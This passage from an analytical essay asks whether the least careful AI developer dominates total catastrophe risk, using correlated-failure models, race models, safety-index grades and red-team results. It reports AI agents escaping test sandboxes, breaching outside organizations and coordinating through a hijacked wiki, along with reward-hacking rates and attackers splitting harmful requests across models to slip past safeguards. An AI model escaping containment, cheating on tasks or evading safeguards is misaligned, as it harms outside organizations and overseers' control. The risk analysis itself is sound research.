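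A company that mainly fears that attackers will use its model rather than a competitor's is therefore playing the weakest-target game, even though the public is not. Grossklags and colleagues found that players of that game usually spend more on protection than is best for the group, because each wants to stay just above the lowest level. The same motive could lead AI companies to strengthen their safeguards. It would have little effect on a developer that doesn't care about its reputation, or whose models people can run without anyone learning which model they used.

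The number of attackers matters as well. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member and the attackers are as strong as their best. This is close to the worst case for misuse, in which one capable group finds the one model that will help it.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examines when a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the total risk, which is when the weakest-link rule holds. For misuse, it lists three conditions, assuming the models are equally capable.

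1. Attackers know about the riskier model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and attackers may use a better-known model instead.
2. Attackers can switch to it cheaply. They call this questionable too. Switching is probably cheap in most cases, but some models need more computing power or are harder to integrate, and moving from a company's hosted service to an open model could be fairly costly.
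3. Attackers gain nothing by using two risky models together. They call this unlikely, because models with different strengths may do more harm in combination than either could alone.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts at a catastrophic attack. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with a competitor's weakly guarded model and a 1 in 10,000 chance with a careful company's well-guarded one. If every attacker uses the weakly guarded model, the hazard is 0.1, and the careful company's safeguards make no difference. If half of them stay with the well-guarded model out of ignorance or habit, the hazard falls to 0.055. In that case the careful company's safeguards remove nearly half of the misuse hazard, and lowering them to the competitor's level would raise it back to 0.1.

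If the third condition fails, the hazard is higher than the weakest-link rule predicts. If using both models together raised the chance of success to 1 in 500, and everyone did so, the hazard would be 0.2, twice what the less guarded model alone would produce. The careful company could then halve the hazard by making its own model useless for the attack. That may be hard, because an attacker might ask the well-guarded model innocent-looking technical questions and save the openly harmful ones for the other model. A safeguard that looks for harmful requests could miss the innocent-looking ones.

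The first two conditions probably hold better for skilled, well-funded attackers than for amateurs. A state-sponsored group can test every available model and afford the computers to run an open one. But it is also better at combining models, so the weakest-link rule may not exactly describe even the most dangerous attackers.

The assumption that the models are equally capable matters at least as much as the three conditions. For misuse, the least safe model is the one that gives attackers the best overall chance of success, which isn't always the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose an attacker gets past one model's safeguards in one attempt out of ten, and then has a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the model's help. The overall chance is 2 percent. If a second model has no safeguards but its help gives only a 1 percent chance, the attacker does better with the guarded model. This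 could explain why the group that used Claude Code for its attacks did not download an open-weight model instead.

Attackers can also try one model after another. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of defeating one company's safeguards and an independent 5 percent chance of defeating another's. If it tries both, its chance of getting help from at least one is 14.5 percent, close to the sum, so the less vulnerable company's safeguards still matter. The weakest-link rule fits best when one model is so easy to misuse that attackers have no reason to try another.

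Model theft works similarly. A thief who wants any model of a certain capability will target the company that guards its model least well, and better security at other companies won't prevent the theft. But only companies with a sufficiently capable model count, so if one company is far ahead, the risk of theft depends on that company's security.

### Accidents and loss of control

Williams and colleagues treat accidents differently, because nobody chooses where they happen. They define accident risks as harms from models that behave in unintended ways, and their examples include bad health advice and damage to users' mental health. Such harm is likely to grow with the number of people who use a risky model. If one company's model is already unsafe and a second company weakens its safeguards, the second company's users face the danger too.

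Suppose a large company has 500 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 5,000 people. A small competitor has 10 million users and harms one in 10,000, or 1,000 people. The competitor is ten times as dangerous per user but harms a fifth as many people. If the large company lowered its safety standard to the competitor's, the total harmed would rise from 6,000 to 51,000. Under the weakest-link rule, the total would not change, because the lowest standard in the industry would be the same.

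These are many separate harms rather than one catastrophe, but a catastrophic accident could also become more likely with use, if each use is another chance for it to happen. Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which come from how AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow as companies deploy more risky models.

They consider the weakest-link rule even less plausible for loss of control. They write that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two such models could double the probability. If the models are independent, the exact figure is 1.99 percent. Making either model safe would remove about half of the risk.

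Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems could amplify one another's harmful behaviour by accident, or deliberately exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. Total risk could then exceed the sum of what each developer's risk would be if it were the only one, because a system that its developer could otherwise have contained might become uncontrollable once a competitor's system had also escaped. The rule that total risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks still holds, since each developer's risk has to include whatever its system could do with help from the others. The suggestion is speculative, and Williams and colleagues don't estimate how likely it is. If it is right, a developer that prevents its own system from escaping also makes its competitors' systems less dangerous, which is the opposite of what the weakest-link rule implies.

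## What if failures are shared, or only the first developer to succeed matters?

Adding up hazards assumes that developers fail independently and that any of them can cause the catastrophe. But several companies may share a weakness and fail together, or the first company to build a decisive system may leave the others no chance to do damage. Either possibility makes total risk lower than the formula for independent developers gives for the same individual risks, and changes how much the worst developer matters.

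### When safer developers fail only if the riskiest one does

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that RLHF, the training on human ratings that Gleave cited as a success, is now a default part of training many language models. RLHF assumes that human raters can recognize good behaviour. If that assumption failed for very capable models, it would fail at every company that relied on it, and better testing at the careful companies might only sometimes catch the problem.

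In the extreme case, a safer developer fails only when every riskier one fails too. Total risk then equals the riskiest developer's risk, which is the lowest total possible (the Fréchet lower bound).

When developers' failures are shared, total risk can equal the worst developer's risk even if that developer adds little to it. Suppose the worst of six developers has a risk of 10 percent and the other five have 9 percent each. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the worst developer fails in ten, and the other five all fail in nine of those ten because of a weakness all six share. Total risk is 10 percent. If the worst developer closed down, total risk would still be 9 percent, because the other five would fail in the same nine futures. If the other five became perfectly safe instead, total risk would stay at 10 percent, because the worst developer would still fail in all ten. Repairing the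 shared weakness would cut total risk to 1 percent.

When failures are shared in this way, removing the riskiest developer lowers total risk to that of the second riskiest. The riskiest developer therefore adds only the difference between their two risks.

Dung and Mai worry about shared failures for a different reason. They compare seven techniques for making AI safe with seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions. In their example, a developer uses ten protections, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and disaster follows only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the protections fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together. Shared failures have the opposite effect when there are ten developers, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and one failure is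 enough for disaster. Total risk is then 65 percent if the developers fail independently and 10 percent if they always fail together.

Both effects can operate at once. If every company stacks the same overlapping protections, the overlap raises each company's own risk, while the similarity between companies keeps the total below the sum of their individual risks. Copying one another's methods makes the world safer if each company's own risk stays the same, but not necessarily otherwise. Total risk also doesn't measure how many developers fail at once, which could matter if people needed one company's reliable models to contain another's.

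### When developers share part of their risk

A more realistic case has one common failure that strikes everybody, plus separate failures at each company. Let c be the probability of the common failure and h_c = −ln(1 − c) its hazard. Every developer's hazard includes h_c, but the group faces it only once. If the separate failures are independent, the group's hazard is

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ − (n − 1)h_c

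In Case B, where the worst of six developers had a 10 percent risk and the others 3 percent each, the total risk was 22.7 percent if failures were independent. If 2 percentage points of every developer's risk come from one common failure, the total falls to 14.5 percent, or 6.9 percent without the worst developer.

The worst developer matters more here than it did under independence. Its separate failures make up 54 percent of the group's hazard, whereas all its failures together made up 41 percent before. The common failure accounts for two thirds of each careful developer's risk but only a fifth of the worst one's, so counting it once removes more of the careful developers' hazard. In the example with risks of 10 and 9 percent, nearly all of the worst developer's risk was shared, so closing it down achieved little. Sharing therefore strengthens the slogan if it mostly accounts for the careful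 developers' failures, and weakens it if it also accounts for the worst developer's.

Repairing the common failure in Case B would lower the total risk only from 14.5 to 12.8 percent, much less than removing the worst developer would. A weakness that every company has isn't necessarily the largest source of danger. Shared weaknesses can also lie outside the models, since companies can share suppliers, and some of the AI incidents of 2026 happened in tests run by one contractor.

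### Do different companies' models make the same errors?

Nobody can measure c directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Researchers generally find, though, that different models get the same ordinary questions wrong more often than they would by chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

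These figures describe how similar two models' errors are when both are wrong, but total risk depends on how often both fail. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better, so any two models that were both wrong had made the same error. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the models always err together. Two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

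Using different companies' models helped surprisingly little. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. But it was only 0.07 between frontier models and much weaker open-weight ones. If catastrophic failures followed the same pattern, the leading companies would share many of their failures. A developer with a weaker model would mostly add separate risk, provided its model could cause a catastrophe at all.

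Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which of 38 models would fail together. For pairs of models, they measured how much space a compression program could save by storing both models' responses together, after allowing for the characters the responses contained. They then measured how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Models that write differently therefore share fewer errors, but even the least similar pairs shared more than chance would explain.

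Most smaller tests also find that different models tend to fail together. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven frontier systems assessed difficult medical cases, and pairs of them reached the same verdict 74.4 percent of the time, compared with the 66.8 percent expected if their failures were independent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models from six companies on 41 questions. Of the questions that at least one company's model got wrong, 47 percent were ones that at least four of the six got wrong, though the paper reports that the size of this effect is not stable. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on 500 calculation problems, and describes their failures as only partly shared. One exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where the correlation between Claude and Gemini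 was only 0.12, although several other frontier models shared a pattern of errors.

These figures are hard to apply to catastrophes. If two developers each have a 1 percent risk and fail independently, the total risk is 1.99 percent. If they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent developers, the total would be 1.92 percent. If their failures instead had a correlation of 0.56, it would be 1.44 percent. The 7.7 ratio and the 0.56 correlation describe the same experiment, in which the models were wrong about 8 percent of the time, but they imply different totals when failures are rarer. The experiment doesn't show which of the two, if either, would hold for catastrophes.

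A catastrophe also depends on how companies guard their models, monitor their use and respond to warnings, and two companies may differ in these even if their models misjudge the same questions. The studies give good reason to doubt that developers fail independently, but they don't provide a value for c.

### When only the winner can cause the catastrophe

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. The first team to build one wins, even if its AI causes a disaster, so only that team's precautions affect the risk.

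Let w₁ be developer 1's chance of winning and p₁ the risk of catastrophe if it wins, and so on for the others. The winner-only rule then gives

total risk = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Total risk here is the average of the developers' individual risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. It can't exceed the worst developer's own risk, and it is lower if any safer developer has a chance of winning. In Case B, total risk is 4.2 percent if all six developers are equally likely to win, and 6.5 percent if the worst one wins half the time. The worst developer would need a 73 percent chance of winning to account for 90 percent of the total.

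The table shows Case B under the different rules. In the winner-only rows, if a developer drops out, the others' chances of winning rise in proportion.

| Rule | Total risk | Without the worst developer | Without one careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 22.7% | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Two points of every risk shared | 14.5% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Safer developers fail only when riskier ones do | 10% | 3% | 10% |
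| Winner-only, equal chances | 4.2% | 3% | 4.4% |
| Winner-only, worst wins half the time | 6.5% | 3% | 6.9% |

When failures are independent, the world is slightly safer if a careful developer drops out, but if only the first developer to succeed matters, it is slightly more dangerous, because the careful developer might have beaten the reckless one. Much of the case for careful companies staying in the race depends on this difference.

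The winner-only rule fits loss of control best, if one system becomes powerful enough to determine what happens afterwards. It fits misuse poorly, because an attacker can do harm with the model of a company that never wins, and could do so long before any company wins.

### How the race changes the winner's precautions

Precautions take time, so they affect a developer's chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so the less careful of two equally capable teams wins. If capabilities hardly differed and the teams stuck to fixed safety levels, the least careful team would usually win, and total risk would be close to that team's risk.

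But the teams choose their safety levels with their rivals in mind, and this can reverse the result. Suppose each team knows only its own capability x. Armstrong and colleagues find that its best safety level, unless it can afford complete safety, is

s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity, meaning how bad a team considers a rival's success. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable team wins by 0.4 to 0.2, although it is also the more careful. Total risk is 60 percent, which is the safer team's risk. The other team would have had a risk of 80 percent, but it never gets to build its AI.

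The losing developer adds nothing to total risk directly, but it can be the reason the winner is dangerous. Without a rival, the winner would have chosen complete safety, because it would have won anyway. This is the influence reading of the slogan, and it applies even if the rival isn't unusually careless.

Extra competitors usually make things worse. If nobody knows anyone's capability, and both μ and enmity are 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 83 percent with six. Halving enmity would cut the two-team risk to zero. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk at an enmity of 1 rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader can see how close its rival is. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, since the winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that can take precautions and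 still win.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this model to study a pledge by all developers to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing less painful, which works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and promise half of the winnings to causes they value as much as their own success. With the same μ and enmity as before, the paper's formula gives a risk of 42 percent, down from 67 percent without the pledge. A careless developer would also have to sign, and then keep its promise after a win that might have made it powerful enough to ignore the courts.

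### Policies that depend on the rule

The choice between summed hazards and the winner-only rule can change which developer a government should help. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ran the same model with both in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of every developer's chance of not causing one. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding it is the average of those same chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning.

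Two of their results hold under both formulas. First, if developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the world safer only when extra performance makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve. Second, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its competitors fall so far behind that it can spend freely on safety. The second result assumes that performance benefits a developer only by improving its chance of winning.

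Other results depend on the formula. Suppose one developer is better than its competitor at turning computing power into performance, and a government can offer only a moderate subsidy. If better performance makes safety only slightly harder, subsidizing the stronger developer is the better choice under the winner-only rule but the worse one when either developer can cause a disaster. The subsidy widens the gap, and the weaker developer cuts corners on safety to keep up. This matters less under the winner-only rule, because the weaker developer is less likely to win, but it adds fully to the total risk when either developer can cause a disaster.

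Whether it is better to help the more careful developer also depends on the rule. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive. Under the winner-only rule, when two developers differ enough in this belief, subsidizing the more safety-conscious one is always better than subsidizing the other. They write in the abstract that helping a much more safety-conscious developer is typically better for safety, but the result doesn't hold in the paper's main version, where either developer can cause a disaster.

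If being safety-conscious means expecting a disaster to do more harm, subsidizing the less concerned developer is often better, even under the winner-only rule. The subsidized developer can then afford more safety, and its more concerned rival is less tempted to cut corners in response. This result is surprising, and I would not base a policy on it.

Jensen and colleagues found all these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values. They describe the patterns as robust observations rather than proofs.

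### When the most advanced developer sets the danger

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a shared hazard that depends on how far that firm is above the threshold, rather than on a sum or an average.

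A firm that is behind adds nothing to this hazard, and two firms level with each other are no more dangerous than one. If g is half of full speed and both firms start at the threshold, two years of racing puts the frontier one year of full-speed progress above the threshold. The frontier would be just as high if one firm had paused for both years. As with completely shared failures, removing one of two equally dangerous developers doesn't reduce the risk.

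Both firms in this model are equally careful at the same level of capability, so the riskiest developer is the most advanced one. The model is therefore useful for studying whether the leaders can slow down together, but poorly suited to studying a company that lags behind with bad safeguards.

The answer depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival advances. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single effective hazard rate. If firms respond only to their current positions, there are three cases:

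- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to the safety threshold permanently, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but unconditional racing can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off with restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. Anthropic's worry that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused corresponds to the racing outcome. In the other outcome, the leader slows, its rival catches up, and from then on both advance no faster than is safe.

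Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's rival sees its internal progress only after a delay, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead before the rival responds. With g = ½ and a delay of six months, that lead would equal three months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for a range of intermediate hazards, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. When the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, restraint can last however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if no one notices it.

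## How unequal are the risks from today's AI developers?

For the worst of six developers to dominate, its hazard must be 45 times the average of the others, or 72 times if there are nine developers. Outsiders can't observe a company's hazard, so they must infer it from how experts grade its safety practices, how its models behave in tests and what has already gone wrong. The evidence shows large differences between companies, but not that any one company is that far behind all the others.

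### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* compares the safety practices of nine companies. It is the fourth and latest edition of the index, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

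The table compares its scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the July survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | Yes |
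| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | No |

The three leaders' scores hardly changed, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point. Some of the change may come from how the institute measures, since it added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use. The group of companies that answered the survey also changed. In December, Meta was the only American company that had not answered (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). In July, Meta answered and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI did not answer and fell from fourth to seventh.

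The five companies that answered the survey in July hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the survey also gives reviewers evidence they would not otherwise see, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. A company can therefore improve its grade by being more open, without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies report, and it can't judge how much they invest in protecting their models from theft because they rarely publish that.

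Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalizes open-weight models, whose business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. But anyone who wants to misuse such a model can leave those controls out. Axios also notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are worried about advanced AI. Their views may have lowered every company's grade, though this wouldn't necessarily change the ranking.

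The companies' ranking changes between domains. The "Current Harms" domain covers results, such as safety test scores, rather than policies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C− there, just below the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D−. According to Future of Life Institute, Meta had a D+ in this domain in the December edition, so its grade here fell while its overall score rose. The two new indicators are in this domain and may explain some of the fall.

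The companies' grades differ little on "Existential Safety", which covers preparation for losing control of very capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so the six companies with an F all fell below the minimum, but the risks they pose could still differ greatly.

### Why grades can't become ratios of risk

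Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but this ratio does not measure their relative danger, because the scale's zero point is a convention. If an F counted as 1 and an A as 5, the same grades would give a ratio of less than three. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

If the scores did track hazard, and each grade point divided it by a constant factor, the companies would compare as follows:

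| One grade point divides hazard by | Mistral's hazard compared with Anthropic's | Mistral's hazard share | Share of the three F companies | Share of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 times | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| 10 | 214 times | 34% | 76% | 1% |
| 100 | 46,000 times | 52% | 91% | 0.03% |

The factors are invented. Better practices at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could remove up to a seventh of the total hazard if the factor is 2, but would make practically no difference if it is 100.

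The lowest-graded company, Mistral, does not dominate alone in any of these cases, because DeepSeek scores only 0.14 points higher. Each additional grade point would have to divide hazard by millions for Mistral to reach a 90 percent share. If anyone dominates on this evidence, it is a group of companies.

Even that conclusion assumes that all nine companies have equally capable models, which they don't. When the institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable. DeepSeek's hazard may therefore be lower than its grade suggests.

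### How the models behave in tests

Tests of the models themselves show larger gaps than the grades do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, publishes results for 78 models. Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, nearly 80 times as often, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. If these rates were hazards, Google DeepMind wouldn't dominate, because a developer can't dominate if the second-worst has more than a ninth of its hazard. Google DeepMind and xAI would share most of the danger.

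The ranking also changes with the test. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing, such as a web page. Google DeepMind had one of the worst results on another test, but its Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time. The most vulnerable model was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3 percent. Very large gaps in total hazard are most likely when the same company is worse at everything, and these results don't fit that pattern.

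Models from one company can differ widely too. Gray Swan found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. A single figure for the company would depend on which of its models people use and what they use them for.

The gaps are smaller between leading closed models on the tests closest to catastrophic misuse. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons defeated the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 percent. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. The relative difference would be even smaller for an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76 percent chance of defeating GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and would almost certainly defeat Gemini 4 Neon's.

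Open-weight models widen the range. In a November 2026 contest held by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4 percent against Nemotron, an open-weight model. That is 38 times as often, so one developer's safeguards against misuse may be dozens of times weaker than another's. However, succeeding in a contest falls far short of producing a working weapon, and Nemotron's share of the hazard would also depend on how much it could help an attacker once its safeguards had failed.

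### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during internal tests of their hacking ability, several of its models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A fuller report in August revealed that the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had collaborated with one another and reached several other outside systems.

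Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during similar tests and gained unauthorized access to real organizations. It disclosed a fourth in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

Meta's agents also reached the systems of an outside organization. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between July and August. Three were Anthropic's, so the other two companies had one each. If one company carried 90 percent of the hazard of such incidents and the cases were independent, there would be a 92 percent chance that it accounted for at least four of the five. Taken at face value, the count is mild evidence against one company dominating the risk of this kind of incident.

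The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had trouble too. According to Cross, agents in one of its evaluations took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. That is too often to dismiss as a freak event, but the total doesn't show whether one company's model accounted for most of those 10 runs.

Some cases became public late. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. The public learned of this around the start of September, although OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

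Another breach followed in October, when an AI hacking tool called ARTEX left a security researcher's test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). No frontier developer was running the test. Whether such a breach counts toward a frontier developer's risk depends on whether that developer trained the model inside the tool and whether its risk includes what other people build with its models.

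### Are these companies more dangerous or more open?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best grades in the index, yet most of the known incidents involve their models. The grades don't reflect these incidents because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

The incidents may mean that highly graded companies pose more than negligible risk. Their models are among the most capable, and breaking into another organization's systems takes ability. TechRadar distinguishes cases in which models exploited weaknesses to escape from cases in which someone misconfigured the test and left internet access open, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. The first kind suggests that the models are dangerous, and the second that the people running the tests were careless.

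These companies may also test and disclose more. A company that never tests its models' hacking ability can't have an accident during such a test. On the index's risk assessment section, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Anthropic also got the best grade for sharing information, a B+.

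WorkOS discovered the breach five days after it began, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system. The company learned that an AI tool was responsible because the researcher came forward. If the researcher had kept quiet, the case might have looked like any other data theft.

Suppose one company has four incidents and reports them all, while another has 20 and reports only two. The public would conclude that the first company was twice as dangerous, though the second had five times as many incidents.

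Both explanations are probably partly right. A company that tests more finds more of its real hazards. Outsiders can't tell from the published cases how much each explanation contributes, because they don't know how many tests each company ran or how many incidents it kept to itself. Even OpenAI's record may be incomplete, given the long delay over the wiki.

Some of the incidents happened in tests run by the same contractor, so they are not independent evidence about each developer. If a contractor leaves a way to the internet open, models from each of its customers may get out. Such escapes are better evidence about the contractor than about differences between the developers, though each developer is still responsible for choosing the contractor and checking its work.

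Outside auditors could make the record easier to compare across developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a new body for advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. An auditor with access to internal records could count the incidents a company had not published and the tests in which nothing went wrong.

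### Differences in exposure

Grades and test results don't account for the scale of a company's activity, and developers differ greatly in computing power, training runs and users. These differences in scale can cancel or enlarge a difference in care. If attackers made four times as many attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as on Gemini 4 Neon, that would cancel the fourfold difference between the two models in the chemical weapons test.

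If the leading developers train more often and serve more users, their greater exposure probably makes the lowest-graded companies less likely to dominate total catastrophe risk. The effect of exposure is hard to judge for open-weight models because nobody can count all their uses.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and could then revise their own.

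If organizations and governments carry on as they do now, the experts put that probability at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the most severe risks, the highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical precautions, the estimates still exceeded 10 percent for five risks and 5 percent for all 24. Saeri and colleagues caution that these averages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

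The figures can't simply be combined, because the risk categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues write that an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could plausibly belong to two of them. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 89 percent, a figure that Saeri and colleagues do not report.

These estimates cover kinds of risk across the whole industry, not individual companies. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier surveys also assessed the risk from AI as an industry. One of the 24 risks, competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems, would be hard to divide between companies. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 16.6 percent, so they evidently take seriously the idea that developers make one another more dangerous. That supports the influence reading of the slogan but doesn't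 identify which company does the most harm.

An industry-wide figure is consistent with almost any division of the risk among developers. If the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities came from nine developers whose failures were independent, each might carry a risk of 2.7 percent, and no developer would matter more than another. Or one might carry 19.6 percent and the other eight 0.3 percent each, in which case the riskiest would just reach the threshold for dominance. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask experts the same question about each company by name.

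## Is it better to restrain the worst developer or to make all of them safer?

A regulator with limited staff and political support could concentrate on the most dangerous company or raise standards across the industry. Under the weakest-link rule, only action against the most dangerous company would help. When hazards add, both policies lower total risk, and the better one depends on how much of the hazard comes from each company and how much staff and political support each reduction requires.

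### How total risk responds to one developer

Total risk is one minus the product of all the developers' chances of avoiding a catastrophe. If only developer 1's risk changes, the other factors stay constant, so total risk rises in a straight line with p₁. The slope of that line is

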